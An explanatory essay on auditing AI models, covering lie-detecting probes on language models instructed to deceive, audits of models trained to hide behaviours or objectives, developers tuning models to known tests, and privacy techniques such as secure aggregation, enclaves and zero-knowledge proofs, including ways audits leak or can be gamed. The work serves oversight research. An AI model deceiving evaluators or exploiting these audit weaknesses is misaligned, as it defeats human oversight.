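The experiment probably exaggerates the importance of compute. An auditor can subtract one average from another without a neural network, but the probe received the raw inputs and the distances between all pairs of queries, a total of 5,450 numbers for 100 queries. Even with layers only one unit wide, a probe with a nominal limit of 500 weights had 5,457. Some of the benefit of a larger probe must come from being better able to process that much input.

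The importance of the number of queries is easier to confirm. Suppose a model approves 50% of one group and 40% of another, and the auditor uses a test with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the auditor queries the model about 50 people from each group, the test will detect the gap about 26% of the time, compared with about 94% for 500 people from each. A fairness auditor therefore loses much more from a tight limit on queries than from being unable to see inside the model.

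### Detecting substituted answers

In the second task, a dishonest owner answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers on artificial data. For each query, the substitute was the most similar input that received the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. The probe had to tell honest responses from substituted ones on models it was not trained on.

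With only the prediction, the probe's AUC was about 0.50, no better than guessing. Adding the score behind the prediction raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, and the first hidden layer by 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. With all of these, the AUC averaged about 0.69, but that average includes probes trained on a single query per model, which hardly beat guessing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

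On average, the score and the last hidden layer each helped slightly more than the first hidden layer. These averages don't quite support the claim in Goyal and colleagues' introduction that early hidden layers help the most in this task. The first layer does stand out because adding it helped after adding the middle layer had not. Goyal and colleagues suggest that it keeps information about the input that later layers have lost.

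How much access helps also depends on how carefully the owner cheats. When Goyal and colleagues chose substitutes by similarity alone, the model's predictions for most of them had low confidence, and an auditor could detect the substitution almost perfectly from just the score.

Black-box auditors can probably do better than an AUC of 0.50 suggests. The probe scored each response separately, but an auditor could compare responses and notice that two nearly identical people had received opposite answers. An auditor with the weights could run the query independently and check the result. Goyal and colleagues did not measure this advantage because the highest level of access they tested was access to activations.

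### Detecting lies

The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public dataset of honest and dishonest replies. A user asks whether a simple statement is true, and a system prompt (instructions the user doesn't see) tells the model to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it normally gets right.

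These are the average AUCs for the four models with the largest probe. A depth of 97% means close to the output:

| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Question and reply | 0.698 | 0.863 |
| Also a summary of the reply's word probabilities | 0.727 | 0.904 |
| Also the hidden layer at 97% depth | 0.924 | 0.981 |
| Also the layers at 95%, 90% and 80% | 0.937 | 0.987 |
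| Also the layers at 60% and 20% | 0.941 | 0.993 |

Nearly all the benefit of seeing inside the model came from the first hidden layer revealed. On average, 100 transcripts with that layer gave a higher AUC than 3,000 without it. Mistral's model was an exception, where 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave an AUC of 0.883 and 100 transcripts with one gave 0.849. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the AUC by at most 0.035.

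The table overstates what a black-box auditor would miss. The probe received the text as word counts compressed into 128 numbers, which discards word order. Every lie in this test is a wrong answer to a factual question, so an auditor could catch most of them by looking up the answers.

The hidden layers also gave the probe information that the text did not. Goyal and colleagues ran each transcript through the model with its system prompt but left that prompt out of the text shown to the probe. Since activations retain traces of everything earlier in the context, the probe may partly have detected the instruction to deceive, which would mean the layer helped the auditor by leaking confidential text. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

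The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With all layers and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Deeper access sometimes lowered the AUC. In one test, the model lied by changing its usual answer to a multiple-choice question when the user had harmful intent. On Meta's Llama, the AUC was 0.57 with word probabilities and 0.49 with all the hidden layers. In another test, where the model lied by denying that it knew the answer, full access raised the AUC on Alibaba's Qwen from 0.63 to 0.87.

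An owner could reveal much less than a full set of activations. Goyal and colleagues averaged each layer over the reply's tokens and compressed the result to 256 numbers, whereas Llama produces 8,192 numbers per token at each layer. A simple linear classifier using the 97% layer had AUCs between 0.971 and 0.997 with the compression and between 0.994 and 1.000 without it. Goyal and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could recover text from the 256 numbers. Choosing a late layer is not enough by itself to protect the text, since attackers have recovered prompts even from last-layer activations.

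These results are only a rough guide to real audits. The first two tasks used tiny classifiers and artificial data, and the third covered one kind of audit on benchmark transcripts. Goyal and colleagues describe their scores as lower bounds, because a better method might achieve more with the same resources. The estimated value of seeing hidden layers would therefore fall with a better black-box method and rise with a better white-box one.

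### What each audit needs and what it could expose

This table compares what each audit needs with what it could expose:

| Audit task | Signal needed | Records behind the signal | What the auditor could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap, artificial people | Predictions | The auditor's own inputs | No one's record |
| Fairness gap, real applicants | Predictions and each person's group | Applicants' records | Nothing further, if it already holds the records |
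| Substituted answers | Scores and activations, including an early layer | The auditor's own queries | Possibly the record that the owner substituted |
| Lies in tests | One late hidden layer | The auditor's own prompts | Confidential instructions in the model's context |
| Lies in real use | One late hidden layer, or a score from a probe | Users' conversations | Messages and their context from activations; little beyond the verdict from one score per conversation |
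| Search for harmful inputs | Gradients with respect to the prompt's embeddings | The auditor's own prompts | No one else's input |
| Tracing an output to training data | A gradient or influence score for each record | Training records | Often the full text from gradients; far less from scores |
| Review of training data | The data itself | Training records | Nothing further; it has the data |

In every task where the auditor can query the model, it might also extract memorised training data.

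Withholding gradients from an auditor that searches for harmful inputs would weaken the audit and protect mostly trade secrets, because the auditor supplies the prompts. Hiding every layer of the model hardly weakens a fairness audit of real applicants, but it leaves the applicants' records exposed. Releasing only group approval rates would protect them better. Limiting queries makes memorised data harder to extract, but it weakens fairness audits the most because they need many queries.

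### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. A model has far too many possible inputs to test, so queries can reveal failures but provide only weak evidence that there are none. A developer that knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place. An auditor limited to queries also can't tell whether a safe answer came from the model or from a filter around it. Casper and colleagues worry that weak audits create false confidence, and that today's limited access may become the standard in later rules.

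One of their examples, in which an auditor checks whether a model panders to its users' politics, is less convincing. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be good evidence against pandering. But a language model's activations preserve its prompt so well that a capable classifier would nearly always succeed, whether the model panders or not.

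Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access is the necessary minimum and suits many audits. The same training data or procedure can produce models that behave differently, so an auditor has to test the trained model itself. Black-box tests reveal less about a company's technology, and an auditor can reuse them when the company changes the model's design. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, one practical reason for the interest in such tests is that AI companies have become more secretive.

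Cen and Alur's main example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. These audits compare selection rates by sex and race. Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access, provided the auditor knows what the applicant population looks like. Goyal and colleagues' fairness results support this view.

Cen and Alur overstate two benefits of black-box access. An owner can substitute answers, so black-box results are not guaranteed to be faithful to how a system behaves in practice, as they write, and their own list of open problems includes manipulation. New York's rules require historical data when there is enough of it, so an auditor who sees nothing inside the model might still handle real applicants' race, sex and scores, even though Cen and Alur expect black-box access to ease concerns about data privacy.

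Cen and Alur also show that the legal presumption determines who loses when evidence is limited. If the law presumes that a model complies, the auditor must prove otherwise, and a company benefits from disclosing little. In the earlier example with 50 people per group, the discriminatory model would escape detection about three times in four. If the law presumes that the model does not comply, the company has a reason to disclose enough to clear itself. Local Law 144 calls for statistically significant results without specifying which presumption applies.

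The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits can't establish a developer's intentions, and that some audits, such as checking whether a model has forgotten data, may need more information. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones.

More recent evidence is mixed. *AuditBench* (2026) had an AI agent investigate models trained to conceal behaviours such as flattery and self-promotion. The agent succeeded most often with black-box tools that organised the questioning for it. White-box tools raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models but made little difference on another. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not.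 Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, the exercise doesn't show whether the weights alone would have been enough.

Brundage and colleagues propose matching an auditor's access to the level of assurance the audit should provide. Their first level, which they recommend as the minimum for frontier AI, requires black-box access plus output probabilities and the model's written reasoning. They estimate that such an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. The second level, their near-term goal for the leading companies, adds grey-box access and might cost $1 million or more. The third requires white-box access.

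These levels combine access to the model with access to people's records. The second includes subsets of the training data, and the third includes the training data itself. An auditor who only needs activations from their own prompts could work without any training data, so a contract could grant deep access to the model but not to the training records.

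## Secure aggregation, encrypted computation, enclaves and proofs

Some audits need real people's records, such as patients' scans to measure how often a diagnostic model misses tumours, or users' logs to check whether a video site promotes extreme content. Several techniques let the auditor receive the result of the calculation without receiving the records. Secure aggregation is the one most closely tied to joint training.

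### Adding up masked values

In secure aggregation, a server learns the sum of several parties' numbers but none of the numbers themselves. Suppose one party holds 5 and another holds 7. They privately agree on a random mask, say 100. The first party adds the mask to its number and sends 105, and the second subtracts the mask and sends −93. The server adds the two messages and gets 12.

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) turns this idea into a protocol for phones that jointly train a next-word predictor. Every pair of users shares a mask, and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. With a limit of 1,000, the −93 becomes 907. If the users draw each mask uniformly from 0 to 999, a message of 105 is equally likely whatever value it hides, so the server learns nothing from it alone.

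Phones lose their connections, and a missing message leaves masks in the total that nothing cancels. Here is the same example with a third party:

| Party | Value | Masks | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +100 (with B), +30 (with C) | 135 |
| B | 7 | −100 (with A), +50 (with C) | −43 |
| C | 4 | −30 (with A), −50 (with B) | −76 |

The three messages add up to 16. If C drops out, the server gets 92, which is the correct 12 plus the 80 that C's message would have cancelled. Each user therefore splits its masks into shares in advance and gives one share to every other user. A set number of users, more than half, can rebuild a mask from their shares, and fewer than that learn nothing about it. A and B send the server their shares of C's masks so that it can subtract the 80.

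This repair would expose C if its message were late rather than lost. The server would already know C's masks when the −76 arrived, and could work out the 4. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore make every user add a second mask, known only to that user, and split it among the other users too. If C's own mask is 20, it sends −56. For any one user, the others will help the server remove either the shared masks or the user's own mask, but never both. The server removes the shared masks of users who dropped out and the individual masks of users who stayed, so C's late message still has 20 added to it.

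The original protocol has five rounds: advertising keys, sharing keys, collecting masked inputs, checking consistency and unmasking (*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*, 2022). To save bandwidth, each pair of users agrees on one short secret and expands it into a long list of masks. With 1,024 users and vectors of about a million numbers, each user sends 1.73 times as much data as without protection. *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2022), a survey, describes the protocol as inefficient at large scale.

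The server might also lie about who dropped out. The threshold for rebuilding a mask must then be more than two thirds of the users, or more than four fifths if the server can also read some users' memory. The group's full paper, *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017), also proves the protocol secure against a malicious server.

### What the total still reveals

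The server learns the exact total, which can reveal private information. In a next-word predictor, some weights have a nonzero gradient only if the user typed a particular word. The server can therefore infer from the summed gradient that somebody typed the word, but not who. If only two parties take part, either can subtract its own number from the total to get the other's.

Attacks such as DAGER recover many texts from one summed gradient, whether those texts came from one party or ten. Secure aggregation would therefore hide only which party each text came from, and the text itself can reveal that, for example because a hospital letter usually names the hospital.

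### Forward but not back in vertical learning

Secure aggregation suits the forward pass in aggVFL, where the top model only adds the feature parties' outputs. Suppose three feature parties compute 0.8, −0.3 and 0.4 for the same user. If they mask these numbers, the label party learns only the total of 0.9, which is all it needs for the prediction. It can't apply a reconstruction attack to a single party's activation because it never sees the individual activations. But it still learns a combined score for a named user.

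Secure aggregation hides a feature party's activations from the label party only if at least two feature parties take part and don't share their individual outputs with it. With only one feature party, the total is that party's activation, or the label party can recover the activation by subtracting its own output if it also contributes features. Dropouts also do more damage than in horizontal learning, where losing a phone removes only some examples. When a feature party drops out, every record loses some of its columns, and recovering the sum of the remaining outputs doesn't restore the prediction.

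A trained top model usually concatenates the activations. Its first layer multiplies them by weights and adds up the results, so the feature parties could each do their own multiplication and use secure aggregation for the addition. But they would then be running part of the top model, which gives them more information for inferring labels.

Secure aggregation protects features in the forward pass, but it doesn't stop the returned gradients from exposing labels, because a feature party needs a separate gradient for each record. Summing the gradients across parties wouldn't help either, since in aggVFL every party receives the same one. Encrypting the gradients doesn't fully solve the problem, because the decrypted batch total can still reveal labels.

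### One owner or several

In an audit of one company, there is no other party's signal to hide the company's own. The company could share masks among its own servers, but the total would still be the company's signal. An auditor that asked for the activations from one conversation would receive exactly those activations.

An audit across several hospitals or deployers is different. Suppose a model misses 12 of 400 tumours at one hospital, 9 of 300 at another and 30 of 300 at a third. With secure aggregation, the auditor learns that the model missed 51 of 1,000 tumours, or 5.1%, and no hospital reveals its own figures. But the auditor doesn't learn that the model misses 10% of tumours at the third hospital, which may be the most important finding. Secure aggregation also doesn't check the inputs, so a hospital that reported too few errors would be hard to identify.

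A single owner can instead aggregate its own records, for example by releasing the average activation over 10,000 conversations. It needs no masks, because it already sees every record. The protection comes from the number of records in the average, so somebody has to enforce a minimum. An auditor that can choose the records could still request two averages that differ by one conversation, so the owner also needs control over what the auditor computes. The auditor needs evidence that the average is genuine, because otherwise it has only the owner's word.

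### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets one party do arithmetic on numbers that only another party can read. Suppose an auditor has a secret linear probe with weights $(3,-1)$, and the owner has an activation $(2,5)$. The auditor encrypts the two weights so that the owner can't read them, then sends them over. The owner multiplies the encrypted 3 by 2 and the encrypted −1 by 5, adds the results, and returns the encrypted sum, which it can't read either. The auditor decrypts the sum and gets the score, 1, without seeing the activation.

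Unfortunately, the owner also can't tell what question it has answered. An auditor could send $(1,0)$ and then $(0,1)$ and read the activation one number at a time. If the auditor's question is secret, the owner can't refuse it for being too intrusive. The same conflict arises with enclaves.

Multi-party computation, which Blind Justice uses for fairness certificates, calculates on secret shares of each party's numbers. Small calculations are practical, and LinkedIn already averages results under encryption, but neural networks are much more expensive. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training an eight-layer image network with multi-party computation, with protection against participants who cheat, could require up to 5 petabytes of communication and cost $450,000 in network fees.

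In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) considers homomorphic encryption impractical for large language models by several orders of magnitude and expects similar problems with multi-party computation. Bicakci suggests running the model in a hardware enclave and using encryption only for small steps such as combining scores.

Keeping the model out of the encrypted part also saves computation. In the private-retrieval audit by Godinot and colleagues, the owner commits cryptographically to a database of answers, so the auditor can check that the answers it retrieves match the committed ones.

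### The auditor's secrets

So far the records to protect have mostly been the owner's, but auditors have secrets too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems*, define the problem in terms of what each side wants to hide and what it needs from the other. If $P_M$ and $P_E$ are what the model owner and the evaluator want to keep private, and $R_M$ and $R_E$ are what each requires from the other, there is a mutual privacy problem when

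$$P_M\cap R_E\neq\varnothing\quad\text{and}\quad P_E\cap R_M\neq\varnothing$$

For example, the evaluator may need activations that the owner considers trade secrets, and the owner may want to watch the evaluator's work to check that it stays within the agreed limits.

A test set loses its value if its questions end up in training data, because a high score may then reflect only memory. Tests of biological or hacking skills may also contain dangerous information. The scoring method can be worth hiding too. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and changed how the engine controls worked outside it. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place, so it wouldn't need software to detect one.

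Most outside evaluators send their prompts through an interface that the model's owner runs. Some owners offer not to keep logs, but evaluators may not be able to verify this. For that reason, the creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one.

### How an enclave works

An enclave is a protected environment inside a processor. It encrypts everything it holds in memory, so the company that runs the computer can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two parties that distrust each other can use one. During manufacture, the chip maker burns secret numbers into the chip, from which the chip derives a key for signing messages. The maker publishes a certificate for that key. Before anyone sends data, the enclave has to identify its software, a process called remote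 attestation:

1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes.
2. The chip signs the hashes together with a random number that the user has just supplied, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
3. The user checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to.
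4. If everything matches, the user sends its data through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave.

A hash is useful only if the user knows which software it belongs to. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, anyone can compile it and compare the hashes. The lowest layers of a chip's software are closed source, so users must trust the chip's maker for those.

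In an audit, the owner and the auditor both run these checks. The owner then sends the model to the enclave, the auditor sends the test set, and the enclave runs only code both have approved. Both must trust the chip maker not to collude with the cloud provider and to have built a chip without exploitable flaws. Researchers have found such flaws before, including ways to infer secrets from a chip's timing and other side effects.

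Attestation certifies only that an approved model processed the unaltered input and that nobody changed the output afterwards. As Bicakci writes, it "does not certify that the model made a good decision".

### The PySyft pilots

OpenMined, a non-profit, develops PySyft, open-source software for this kind of joint work. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes the basic procedure. The auditor writes code using mock versions of the owner's data and models. If the owner approves the code, the owner's server runs it on the real ones and returns the answer.

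In 2023, four outside researchers queried logs of user interactions with the recommendation systems of LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion, according to a UK government case study, *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*. The raw data stayed with the companies, and every answer included noise for differential privacy. PySyft enforced a limit on the total information released, but the companies chose the limit. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, report one finding, that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

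The Dailymotion and LinkedIn researchers worked with data that the companies already held and had no secret test set. For an audit with secrets on both sides, OpenMined added an enclave. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 rehearsal with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which used an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip on Microsoft's cloud. The model was GPT-2 and the test set was five rows of biology questions. Both were public, so no secret was at risk. Agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes. Data transfer and computation took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest reviewing and approving code, with everyone on the same call. The evaluator could see the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

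In August 2026, Google announced the first such test with real secrets on both sides. AVERI, an independent auditing institute, evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own prompts. The model ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud. NVIDIA has measured a slowdown of less than 5% for such enclaves. Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing.

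Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in their announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report shows that this depends on trusting Google more than the design intends. Some of Google's code for running Gemini was proprietary and would have taken too much engineering to replace, so the evaluators couldn't inspect everything. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's own service also signed and verified the attestation report. The usual argument for enclaves is that a cloud provider can't cheat without the chip maker's help, but here the cloud provider also owned the model, wrote uninspected code that handled the prompts, and checked the enclave's identity.

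The evaluators wrote or commissioned the prompts in both Gemini tests, so no user conversations were involved. The records most at risk were Google's training data, which a model can memorise and repeat in its answers. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged Gemini's answers themselves, so the enclave would not have stopped them from reading any training text in those answers.

### Audits that users can check

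An audit also needs to cover the model that people actually use. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to verify this. The auditor's code runs in an enclave, which publishes a single result along with hashes of the model, the code and the test set. The company later serves the model from another enclave. A user who sends a prompt receives signed evidence that the answer came from the model with that audit result.

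Schnabl and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics chip. They compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each to make it fit, except in the run on a graphics chip:

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics chip, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
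| Accuracy on general knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

In Schnabl and colleagues' tests, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. Their introduction gives a factor of 21.7, but that matches the ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%, and most of the remaining extra cost came from the lack of a graphics chip. They expect enclaves on graphics chips to reduce the cost to about five times that of ordinary use. The Gemini tests have since used such enclaves.

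Schnabl and colleagues let a company audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, with signed evidence that the compressed model was made from the full one. This evidence doesn't show that the two behave alike, and their accuracy scores differ by more than seven points. An auditor would need separate evidence that compression hadn't changed the behaviour being tested.

Users of this system have to trust Amazon, which makes the enclave. Running the same audit on several makers' chips would let each user choose which maker to trust for the result. But it would weaken secrecy, because one broken enclave would be enough to leak the model or the test set.

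### Proofs without a trusted machine

A zero-knowledge proof lets an owner show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. The owner keeps the data and the model on its own computers, and nobody has to trust a chip maker. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built an audit system on such proofs, ZKAudit, which works in three steps:

1. The owner publishes cryptographic commitments to its training records and its final weights. These reveal neither, but the owner can't change the records or weights later without anyone noticing.
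2. The owner proves that training on the committed records produces the committed weights.
3. A user proposes an audit function $F$. The owner computes $F(\text{data},\text{weights})$ and publishes the answer with a proof that it is correct.

To make a proof, the owner has to express the whole calculation as equations between whole numbers. For division, the equation is $a=bc+r$ with $0\le r<c$. For instance, 18 divided by 5 gives $b=3$ and $r=3$. This always rounds down, which is a problem in training, because each step changes the weights by tiny amounts that rounding down can distort. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues therefore use

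$$2a+c=2cb+r,\qquad 0\le r<2c$$

which rounds to the nearest whole number. For 18 and 5, the left side is 41, so $b=4$ and $r=1$. On ImageNet, a large image collection, the better rounding raised the accuracy of their models by up to 11 percentage points.

Checking a proof takes about 10 milliseconds, but making one is slow. For one training step on one image with MobileNet v2, an image classifier small enough for phones, it took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision. At the highest precision, one pass through a set of 15,557 skin images would take about 59 days on one machine. Audits of a finished model are much cheaper:

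| Audit | Data | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Is a film ranked lower than the system implies? (within 5 percentage points) | Film ratings | $0.42 |
| The same, within 1 percentage point | Film ratings | $10.59 |
| Do the training images resemble a copyrighted one? | 1,020 flower photographs | $108 |
| How would recommendations change with different training inputs? | Film ratings | $8,456 |

The last audit is expensive because the owner has to prove two training runs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that it still costs only 0.07% of the average financial audit of an S&P 500 company, but they are comparing a small film recommender with some of the largest companies in the world. For language models with tens of billions of weights, Bicakci considers the cost of proofs prohibitive.

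The proofs hide the weights but not the model's architecture. They also don't show that the owner was honest about the training data. For example, an owner could slightly alter a copyrighted image before committing to it so that the similarity test misses it.

Confidential-DPproof, a 2024 system, uses zero-knowledge proofs to let a model's owner prove that it trained the model with the promised differential privacy noise, without revealing the data or the weights. For people in the training data, this may be more useful than an audit that tries to extract their records, since a different attack might succeed where the audit's failed.

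### Who approves the question

In the OpenMined pilots that Beers and Toner describe, the model's owner could refuse any question. Beers and Toner argue that companies can no longer cite privacy as a conclusive reason for refusing outside researchers, and that legislation could require companies to cooperate with important projects. ZKAudit also lets the owner refuse. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that the audit function $F$ could simply output the training data, in which case the owner may decline to take part.

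The owner has to see a question to judge it. Bucknall and colleagues criticise ZKAudit and the basic PySyft procedure for this, since both reveal the auditor's method to the company under audit. Trask and colleagues offer a compromise in which either side can hide parts of its code. The software guarantees that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. A company could hide how its model works, and an auditor could hide how it scores the answers.

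But the audit's result also leaves the enclave, and hidden code may affect that result. An auditor with access to activations could use only multiplication and addition to compute a "score" whose digits encode a user's message. Restricting the result's format limits how much it can leak. A score between 0 and 1 with two decimal places has 101 possible values, so it carries less than 7 bits, which is not enough to identify one token from a typical language model's vocabulary. Repeated runs would reveal more, so the parties also have to limit the number of runs or add noise.

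People whose records are used in the calculation have no say in it. Dailymotion and LinkedIn decided how much the answers could reveal about their users. An enclave requires approval from whoever supplies the data or the model, usually a company or an institute.

Even a yes-or-no audit answer can disclose that a person's record was in the training set. ZKAudit's copyright audit tests whether a training set contains anything similar to a given item. If the item is a patient's scan, the same test performs membership inference, and its result is proven, whereas the attacks on weights and outputs could only estimate membership. The proof reveals nothing beyond the answer, but the answer can be as sensitive as a diagnosis.
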